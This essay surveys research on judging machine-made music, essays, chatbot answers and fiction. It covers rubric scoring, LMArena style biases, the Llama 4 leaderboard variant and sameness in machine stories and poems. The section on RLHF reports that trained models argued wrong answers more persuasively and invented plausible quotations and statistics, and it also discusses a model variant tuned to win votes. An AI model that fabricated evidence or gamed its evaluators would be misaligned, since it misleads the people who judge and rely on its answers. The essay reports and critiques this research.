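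Detection software can identify a song as machine-made even when a person finds it completely convincing or enjoyable, because the software measures something different. A generator typically builds its sound wave from a much coarser signal, which can leave faint peaks at regular frequencies. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) describe such peaks in *MUSEBENCH*, a test of 11 detectors on more than 361,000 tracks, along with odd chord progressions and playing that would be physically impossible for a human. Deezer says in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the traces its own detector uses are usually inaudible. The company claims the detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000.

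### How judging a song differs from judging a page

Someone listening to music hears the composition, performance and recording at once, while someone reading a story has only the words to judge. A listener may dislike a good tune because the singer sounds robotic, or forgive a dull one because the production is rich. The Oregon test isolated the composition by having one pianist play all three pieces. A test of Suno songs can't do that because Suno generates the composition, performance and recording together.

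Music also lacks some of the faults that give machine prose away. Apart from its lyrics, a song makes no claims that could be false. Repetition, which the best judges of GPT-3's writing looked for, is normal in music, and a chorus that never came back would seem like a mistake. EMI analysed where its source pieces repeated material in order to reproduce the pattern.

A song plays at a fixed speed, whereas a reader can skim a paragraph or go back to an odd sentence. The songs that Figueiredo and colleagues used lasted between one and a half and four minutes, so hearing a whole pair took at least three. Listeners took just under three minutes per pair on average, excluding a few who took more than half an hour. Most must have decided before the end of at least one song, so they could easily have missed weaknesses in how a song develops.

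### A third of uploads, under 0.5% of listening

In August 2026 Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, said on a podcast that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than a third of the music uploaded to the service each month but less than 0.5% of plays. On Deezer, AI tracks peaked in June 2026 at more than half of new uploads, or about 90,000 a day, but accounted for 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI music would make up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service.

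Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, takes the contrast between AI music's share of uploads (a third) and its share of plays (0.5%) as a sign that nobody seems particularly interested in hearing it. This comparison exaggerates the gap because new uploads compete with every recording already on the service, including decades of favourites. Suppose that all the music uploaded in the past year gets 6% of plays, and that listeners treat human and AI tracks alike. AI tracks that made up a third of those uploads would then get 2% of plays. The actual 0.5% would be a quarter of that, whereas comparing it directly with a third makes the shortfall look almost seventyfold. The 6% is invented, but a fair comparison needs some figure for new music's share of plays.

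Many of the tracks were also never meant to find an audience, so their quality hardly matters to the people who upload them. The Next Web (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which someone uploads thousands of generated songs and pays for bots to play them. Streaming services divide a pot of money according to plays, so a few fake plays per track can earn royalties across many tracks without attracting much attention.

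Promotion is another explanation. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why so few people hear them. But the policy can't be the whole reason if Apple's share is just as low without it. *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes Apple as labelling AI music without hiding it or ranking it lower. The visible labels can't explain the low figure either, because they were due only later in the year, according to Alston's *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (2026).

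Habit probably plays a large part. People return to songs they know, and Barmack points out that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. An anonymous track gives them nobody to follow or see in concert. Some AI acts have overcome this by acquiring a persona. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes Xania Monet, a singer who exists only as an avatar. The Mississippi poet Telisha Jones writes the words and turns them into songs with Suno. The songs have reached the Billboard charts and earned a record deal.

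Dislike of the technology may add to the effect, as author labels do in fiction. The same article reports a survey by the analytics company Luminate in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. About a third of respondents were indifferent. People who dislike the idea may still play a song if they don't know how it was made.

A streaming service could separate these explanations by recommending unknown human and AI tracks equally often, without labels, and counting how many people finish them, save them and play them again. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer tried something closer to the opposite, taking AI songs out of its playlists to see how many people would still play them. That measures how many people look for AI music, not how many would enjoy it if it came on.

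## Essays and answers that score well for fluency and confidence

Teachers usually have to justify the scores they give essays, and many use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a Korean study in which essays by language models averaged 71.79 points out of 100 and those by school students averaged 53.44.

Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked the same 30 argumentative essays. Students wrote six, and four models from around 2024 (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. The models were prompted to write as elementary, middle or high school pupils, and the students and each model supplied two essays per level.

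The undergraduates had also helped to write the rubric. After guessing who wrote 30 other essays, learning the answers and discussing what they had noticed, they adapted an official Korean framework for assessing argumentative writing into 16 criteria, with 40 points for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. Nobody told them who had written the essays they marked, but they recorded a guess about each one. Their scores may therefore reflect their suspicions about the author as well as the quality of the text.

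| Criterion (maximum) | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitably formal register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Enough evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
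| Creative wording (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| The other eight criteria (40) | 26.06 | 34.51 | +8.47 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

Park and Han emphasise that spelling and register account for 44.7% of the models' lead. But without them, the models would still have won by about 10 of the remaining 85 points, because their essays also had more evidence and a clearer structure. The heavy weighting of expression doesn't explain the lead either, since it grew to about 23 points when Park and Han gave content, organisation and expression equal weight.

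The models did less well at writing like schoolchildren. Essays they wrote in the role of an elementary pupil averaged 67.25, while real elementary pupils averaged 42.50 and real high school students 64.00. Each student average comes from only two essays, so these figures are rough, but a model that imitated a young pupil accurately would have written less competently and lost many of those points.

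### Full marks and the points that remain

An essay received all 10 points for spelling if it had fewer than one error per 100 words, so a 500-word essay with four mistakes scored the same as one with none. All 72 ratings of machine essays (24 essays, three readers) were 10. The spelling scores therefore separated the models from the students but, because of this ceiling effect, could not be used to rank the machine essays against each other.

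The models averaged at least 94% of the maximum on six criteria that together carry 35 points: spelling (the extreme case), register, word choice, relevance to the topic, a consistent position and suitable evidence. Almost any machine essay could collect about 34 of those points, while the students averaged 22. This difference accounts for two-thirds of the models' total lead.

The rubric is based on a framework for diagnosing students' writing ability, and its criteria suit that purpose. A teacher needs to know which pupils drift off topic or write too informally. But two flawless essays defending school uniforms would both get full marks for spelling, register and relevance, even if one says that uniforms promote unity and the other observes that pupils in uniform compete over their socks instead. Their scores might differ only under "creative content", where the printed choices are 0 and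 10.

Creativity was one of the things the readers agreed on least. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when readers give the same essays similar scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. For the three readers' average scores, it was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The agreement on totals partly reflects the wide gap all three readers saw between students and models.

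The readers disagreed about natural phrasing, a criterion that covers Korean that reads like a translation. One rated every model above the students. Another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 and no model more than 0.83. The third gave the students and GPT-4o full marks. The students' lead in creative content is fragile too. Students scored above zero in 8 of 18 ratings and Qwen2 in 5 of 18, so the difference would have disappeared if three ratings had gone the other way. Readers who suspected that a machine wrote an essay may also have been less willing to call it creative, since an AI label lowers people's opinion of a story.

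Of the readers' 1,440 scores, 47 fell between the values printed in the rubric, such as a 4 where it described only a 3 and a 5. These readers may have wanted finer distinctions than the rubric offered. A longer scale for creativity would allow those distinctions, but it would not make readers agree about what is creative.

### Confident answers and missed errors

A perfect average for spelling probably means the essays had very few spelling mistakes. A high score for factual accuracy is harder to trust, because a judge has to look things up. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook factual errors.

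The three researchers had five models of that year write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some answers authoritative and persuasive and others cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked each answer for several kinds of error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller set of answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

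| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers partly because those answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. The table leaves out refusals. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so their figures are imprecise. They are enough to show that the workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, but not that an assertive tone produces more errors.

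First impressions also seem to have influenced the workers. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in it, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on what was asked. Asking for separate scores therefore doesn't guarantee separate judgements. *Style Over Substance* (2025) supports this. Its judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgements.

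The experiment also shows why a judge's overall score can hide what the judge values. When Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating, they found no effect from fluency errors. People presumably dislike bad grammar, but only about 1% of the answers contained any, so there was little to measure. Factual errors lowered the rating, but much less than a refusal to answer did.

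### Training a model on people's approval

If raters miss confident errors, training a model on their ratings might teach it to make such errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Their experiment is well known, but a later re-examination found serious problems with the training.

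Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of each model before and after preference training. In the main task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In a second task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

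For the stories, the researchers scored the model during training with two kinds of reward model, which are programs that predict human ratings. One learned from judgements of similar arguments about stories, and the other from votes on a public chatbot comparison site. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the checks people usually made.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
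|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first row's experiment, people's overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than choosing between the two answers at random. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One wrong answer about academic publishing included made-up quotations full of figures for economic benefits, and a judge approved it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

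In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) described problems in the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the program gave the model only about the first 480. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way can't learn to find the right answer, so it can only raise its score by arguing better.

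Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the chatbot votes, but supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains much of the original failure to improve. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human judges. Similar cuts affected only about a third of the programming problems.

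Members of the original team defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said many developers' software shortens long texts, and real raters don't have time to check a long article. The second point is a fair reason to test a poorly informed rater, but not to hide the story from the model that has to answer questions about it.

The human judgements are still good evidence that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training has the same effect, because a developer would normally let the model read the text. The critics still think the general risk is plausible. In both experiments, tone and argument mattered most when the scorer, human or automated, couldn't easily check the facts. Familiar wording can also influence ratings, and so affect what a model learns from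 them.

### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

The chatbot votes in the second row came from LMArena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

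P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, but the leading models are much closer than that. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led the general ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1,507 points, and every model in the top ten had at least 1,492. A 15-point lead gives the top model about 52% of the votes against the tenth, a small advantage that headlines about which model is "first" rarely make clear.

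Small effects of presentation can therefore change the order. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started the site, describes an attempt to separate such effects from the quality of the answers. The researchers added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, they used the relative difference:

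(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a value of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The researchers put the four features on a common scale and estimated how much each one helped an answer win, along with the strength of every model.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the other features. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is a larger advantage than first place had over tenth in September 2026.

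Among the models that had tied for sixth place, GPT-4o-mini fell to 11th after the adjustment and Grok-2-mini to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth. A version of GPT-4o stayed first, so length and heavy formatting did not fully explain the rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-adjusted ranking as the default in October 2026.

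LMSYS acknowledges that the adjustment can remove some credit that a model deserved. A longer answer may be better because of its length, for example when it works through a problem step by step. The adjustment also doesn't check whether an answer is true, so it wouldn't catch a short, plain, confident error.

### Llama 4 in April 2025

When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled manner of the ranked version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

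LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced changes to its own rules. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that the unmodified Maverick ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its test results.

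The votes for the experimental version were real, and the voters may have enjoyed its answers, but they judged a different model from the one people could download. The two versions may also have differed in ways other than emojis and length, so it's unclear how much of the lost rank came from those two features.

A developer can also gain from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, reported that a few companies had been privately testing several model variants. If ten equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. A company that published only that score would gain half the gap between first and tenth place. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the study's figures, including the share of open models on the site, which it puts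 at 40.9% instead of 8.8%.

### When fluency and correctness stop being informative

Fluency and correctness still matter. Someone who needs a letter to a landlord or instructions for resetting a boiler wants clear sentences and the right facts, and may have no use for original imagery. Voters who like a long answer may need the explanation. In a draft economics paper on demand for language models, Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's estimated gain, and 71% of the gain for coding, to improvements in the models' intelligence. If that estimate is about right, the quality of the answers matters more to users than their presentation.

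Both qualities are also useful for predicting others when many texts lack them. A student who loses control of sentences often has trouble with the argument as well, so a teacher can learn something from the grammar alone. This works less well as the differences in grammar shrink. Suppose that fluency and overall quality have a correlation of *r* across a varied set of texts. If someone keeps only the fluent ones, so that the spread in fluency falls to a fraction *u* of what it was, the new correlation is:

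r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation is 0.6 and the spread shrinks to one-fifth of its original width, the correlation falls to about 0.15, assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. When the texts don't vary at all (*u* = 0), as with spelling in the Korean machine essays, fluency no longer helps to predict which text is better. The same spelling criterion would still be useful for comparing schoolchildren's essays, where spelling varies.

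Correctness can remain informative for longer, because a fluent text may still be wrong, but only if the judge can check it. Accuracy scores can also appear to have reached a ceiling because judges missed errors. In the 2023 experiment, crowd workers found no factual error in 97.8% of the assertive answers, but the researchers' figure was only 75.4%. Before concluding that a set of answers no longer differs in accuracy, an organiser would need someone with enough time and knowledge to check a sample.

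Correctness is often a more limited measure of stories and poems, because they contain few claims to check. A model could fix the astronomy in the passage about the moon by writing that the moon gathers the sun's light instead of its own. The passage would still call the moon a patient lamp, but it would deserve full marks for fluency and correctness.

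## Sameness across thousands of machine stories

To learn how often a model compares the moon to a lamp, a researcher has to make the same request many times and compare the answers. Full marks for the corrected moon passage would not show this. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used this method to study short stories. They sent five plain requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to four small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Just over half of the 20,000 stories contained a lighthouse.

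### Eleven words in 88.3% of stories

Hamilton and Mimno had another model list the first names, places and occupations in each story. They kept the words that at least half of the models used, then used a statistical method to pick out the small group that dominated the collection. This group consisted of one place (lighthouse), three names (Elias, Mara and Elara) and seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). At least one of these 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Adding the next 50 words raised the figure to 98%.

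The models differed in which words they repeated. Gemini wrote "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words and Claude only nine times, while GPT mostly used "Mara" and OLMo used "Elara". "Lighthouse" was common in all four, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

"Lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words in 2,700 contemporary novels and about 3,000 times per million in the machine stories. The researchers also counted the 11 words in 272,600 amateur Reddit stories, which were about as long on average as the machine ones. Their counts imply that at most 1.4% of the Reddit stories contained any of the words. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose the words for being common in the machine stories. A list of 11 words drawn from the Reddit stories would cover more than 1.4% of them, though probably far less than 88%.

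### What the training data can explain

Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of these words only in OLMo, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They trained a program to recognise fiction, then counted these words in the web documents from pre-training and in the examples from post-training. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | OLMo's own stories | Published novels | Web fiction in pre-training | Stories in post-training |
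|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| keeper | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, but still far too rare for simple imitation to explain OLMo's output. OLMo wrote "lighthouse" at about 190 times the rate found in its post-training stories. Of the 78,958 post-training stories that the program found, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

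Hamilton and Mimno therefore found stories that could have taught OLMo the pattern, but didn't show that they had. A single "mayor" or "baker" was enough for a match, so the 3,053 are not all lighthouse stories. In the preference data, the researchers counted only the preferred answers. Preference training depends on the contrast with the rejected answers, so if lighthouses were just as common among those, training wouldn't make the model more likely to write about lighthouses. The researchers didn't run a direct test, which would be to remove the 3,053 stories, train the model again and see whether Elias disappeared. They also couldn't search other companies' data, so their suggestion that all current models probably learned from the same preference data is a guess. They speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the most harmless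 stories, but leave that idea for later work.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse study as "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno partly invite this reading by writing at one point that OLMo learned the words from those examples. But their main finding is evidence against it, because the frequency of the words in the data can't explain how often the model uses them.

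### Sameness in plots

A user who is tired of Elias can tell the model not to use the name, but other names are then likely to become common, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues found when they gave models lists of forbidden names. Their own method worked much better. It keeps a running count of names across all the stories so far, which a model writing each story separately doesn't have, then asks the model for several sets of names and favours the sets with the fewest overused ones. Across 20 models, this cut the average probability that two randomly chosen characters had the same name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

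Changing the names in a story doesn't change its plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) measured sameness in plots. Jenna Russell also led the study of frequent chatbot users. The researchers used a model to derive a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote their own stories from the prompts, with a few refusals. Including the published stories, the collection had 61,608 stories with an average length of nearly 5,000 words.

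To describe each plot without its wording, the researchers next had GPT-5.1 turn every story into a form with fields such as characters, events and time. GPT-5.1 then compared the forms for 600 stories and proposed multiple-choice questions that might distinguish the authors, such as how often a story jumps in time. After merging duplicates, the team had 304 questions, or features, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. On a sample of 240 answers, two human readers each agreed with Gemini slightly more than they agreed with each other.

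| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |
| Narrator addresses the reader | 28% | 7% |

The human stories also had more flashbacks and more ambiguous endings. A separate study, *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), similarly found that machine-written characters reach a definite conclusion more often than human-written ones.

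Russell and colleagues removed 47 features related to style and trained a program to tell human from machine stories using the other 257. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. The F1 score for human stories combines the share of them that the program finds with the share of its "human" labels that are right. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for machine stories, so both kinds count equally even though the collection has five machine stories for every human one. A program that called everything machine-made would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 45%.

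Three programs trained on the full text scored at least 99.7%, so plot isn't the best evidence for detecting machine fiction. But the 93.2% score shows that machine and human stories still differ clearly when the wording is set aside. Editing the prose didn't remove this difference either, as the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9% after Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to cut clichés and purple prose.

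None of these features identifies a machine story by itself. If half the stories in a pile are machine-written, learning that one story's narrator explains the theme raises the probability that a machine wrote it from 50% to 60%. If the story also has no subplots and shows emotion through the body, the probability is about 81%, assuming the three features are independent. A reader could apply these rates to a single story only after someone had measured them across thousands.

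Human stories also varied more as a group. On average, they were about 22% further from the centre of their group than machine stories were from the centres of theirs. In 58% of the sets written from the same prompt, the human story was least like the rest of the collection, compared with 17% expected by chance. This second result is partly due to the design, because the collection had five machine stories for every human one, which made a machine story more likely to have a close neighbour.

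404 Media's headline, "AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad", isn't a fair summary of the research, because nobody rated the stories' quality. A single-track plot with a stated moral is normal in a fable, and about half of the human narrators explained their themes too. According to the article, Russell was an intern at Pangram.

### A million poems

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models with publicly available weights write roughly 1.13 million English poems in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other repeated words were particular to one model or family. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and the smallest Gemma used "plea" in 53%, although no model outside the Gemma family used that word in more than 2%. The Ministral models began about one poem in six with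 "in twilight's hush". A model might repeat itself because it has few alternatives, or because it has many and seldom uses them.

The researchers measured the overlap between two poems by dividing the number of content words they shared by the number of distinct content words across both. For example, one haiku about prison by OLMo began "Cold stone walls confine" and one by Llama began "Cold steel walls confine". The two poems share three of their 19 distinct content words, an overlap of about 0.16. That is also the average for haiku, the most repetitive form. Couplets had the lowest average, 0.08.

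The models nevertheless had large vocabularies. Even the model with the fewest rhymes used 3,794 different rhyming words in 9,817 different pairs. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 poems by people. Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because they can produce unusual rhymes but rarely do.

The gap between 12% and the models' figures is probably exaggerated, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and larger collections contain more different rhymes. One per cent of 20,000 pairs is 200 pairs, while 1% of 2,000 is 20, so the top 1% usually accounts for more of a larger collection. Collection size also makes the models' vocabularies look richer, since anyone who wrote 70,000 poems would use some rare rhymes. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would give a fairer comparison, but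 the human poems would still have been selected by editors, since they came from the Poetry Foundation.

### A program with one excellent story

A program that produced the same excellent story for every request could pass any test based on a single text, but a second request would reveal the repetition. Less extreme repetition takes only a little longer to notice. Someone who drew five stories at random from the lighthouse collection would find a lighthouse in at least two of them about 83% of the time. A quiz reader or prize judge who sees only one story from each source can't notice this repetition.

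Hashimoto and colleagues designed their measure, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), to detect this kind of failure. They started from an ideal judge who has to say whether a person or a machine produced a sentence. They proved that this judge needs only two numbers, the probability that a person would write the sentence and the probability that the machine would. If the first is higher, the best answer is "person", and otherwise it is "machine". The score is twice the judge's error rate, so it runs from 0, when the judge is always right, to 1, when she can only guess. (For the ideal judge, it equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance that limits all detectors.)

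Suppose people write 1,000 equally good stories equally often, and the program always prints the same one of them. A judge who considers only quality has to guess, so the score is 1. A judge who knows the probabilities calls that one story machine-made and the other 999 human. She is wrong only when a person wrote the program's story, which happens in 0.05% of cases. The score is then 0.001.

In practice, the machine's probability comes from the model itself. Nobody can calculate the human probability, so Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowd workers rate how typical each sentence was, on a scale of 1 to 5. In a test on Reddit comments, the average rating was a good guide to how often a sentence really occurred, with a correlation of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers plotted 100 human and 100 machine sentences by rating and model probability, then predicted the source of each one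 from its 16 nearest neighbours. Doubling the error rate gave HUSE. Repeating the procedure with the ratings alone gave a quality score, HUSE-Q, and the difference between the two gave a diversity score:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

Lowering the headline model's temperature to 0.7 raised HUSE-Q but cut HUSE-D so much that HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26. One story in the test was about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, sacking their president. The newspaper's headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model wrote a plainer one. Crowd workers rated both 4.3, but the model's probabilities could still separate them because the model was very unlikely to produce a phrase like "front office".

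HUSE is hard to apply to the stories people now get from chatbots. It requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide in full. It also relies on people's judgement of how common a sentence is, and nobody can usefully judge how likely someone is to write a particular 600-word story. A low score proves that the human and machine texts differ, but they may still differ when the score is high, because a better-informed judge might be able to tell them apart.

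For whole stories, researchers therefore count words or plot features across large collections. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a program with one memorised answer to each request can look varied in such counts if every request is different. *StoryScope* has this weakness because each model wrote only one story from each prompt. The lighthouse study avoided it by repeating the same requests.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

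Measures of similarity can mislead. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from each text, and count texts with similar lists as alike. The lists reflect both wording and ideas, in unknown proportions. Ghods, Liu and colleagues found in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* that models' sameness on such measures disappeared when they continued stories that people had begun. This was a student class project, and according to its opening note, the results mainly indicate flaws in the measures. The models also started from 100 different human openings, which supplied much of the variety. The project does support the narrower point that sameness depends on how much a request leaves open.

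The human stories are another source of doubt. Those in *StoryScope*, which included work by Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates, came from anthologies whose editors had chosen them, perhaps partly for being unusual, while the machine stories were unselected first attempts. Three of the five models also wrote stories about half as long as the human ones, which leaves less room for subplots, although the program's score was the same on stories of matching length. In the lighthouse study, the Reddit authors had answered thousands of different prompts, and thousands of people asked only to "write a story" might repeat one another more.

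In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) dealt with several of these problems. They used 44 prompts from Reddit, each with amateur stories of 200 to 300 words. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the writers were unlikely to have read one another's work. Models wrote from the same prompts. People read three stories and chose which of two had a plot closer to the third. When the third story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, they chose the different model's story 91% of the time.

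When the third story was by a person, the human judges still chose a machine's story as closer to it than another person's in 8 of 11 cases. Chance would produce a result like that about 11% of the time, so it is weak evidence that machine stories resemble a kind of average human story. An automatic method that matched people's choices 82% of the time gave a similar result on a much larger set, rating the second human story as closer in only 31% of comparisons. The finding that machine stories resemble one another therefore doesn't depend only on famous authors, different prompts or automatic measures.

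People also rarely ask for a story in three words. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction. In more than 30 of these conversations, one user kept revising a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to end her parents' forced marriage. A request that specific leaves the model little room to introduce Elias. The 88.3% is the share of stories containing those words when the user specifies almost nothing, not the share of all chatbot fiction.

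More detailed requests reduce the sameness but don't remove it. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports that the same model produces markedly different novels depending on the prompts and how people work with it. It also cites a study in which expert prompts changed the stories' conventions but did not reliably make the plots seem more varied. Matthews and Hamilton specified a subject and usually a form for every poem, yet the word "light" still appeared in more than 40% of them.

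### One reader and a whole collection

Even if the sameness is real, it may not harm individual readers. A parent who wants one bedtime story loses nothing if another family's story also has a lighthouse. Some people want repetition. Gupta and colleagues describe users who asked for variations of nearly the same story, sometimes for months, and argue that many did so because they enjoyed it. Readers of romances and detective novels also return for familiar plots.

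Sameness is a clearer problem for anyone who deals with a whole collection, such as an editor with a thousand submissions or a teacher who wants to hear thirty pupils' ideas. Each writer may still have a good reason to use the model. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which stories passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Either a different person or an AI handled each stage. Non-expert readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the all-AI stories were also more alike. A writer who cared only about the rating of one story would let the AI do everything, and if every writer did so, the collection would become less varied.

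Li and colleagues then put one person into an otherwise all-AI process. Variety increased whether that person wrote the plan or revised the story, but creativity ratings fell below the all-AI level only when the person revised. Each arrangement had only about two dozen complete sequences, and the researchers measured variety with semantic distances, so the doubts about such measures apply here too. The result for planning is still plausible, because the person decides what the story is about before the AI can.

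## How sampling and training on ratings make prose generic

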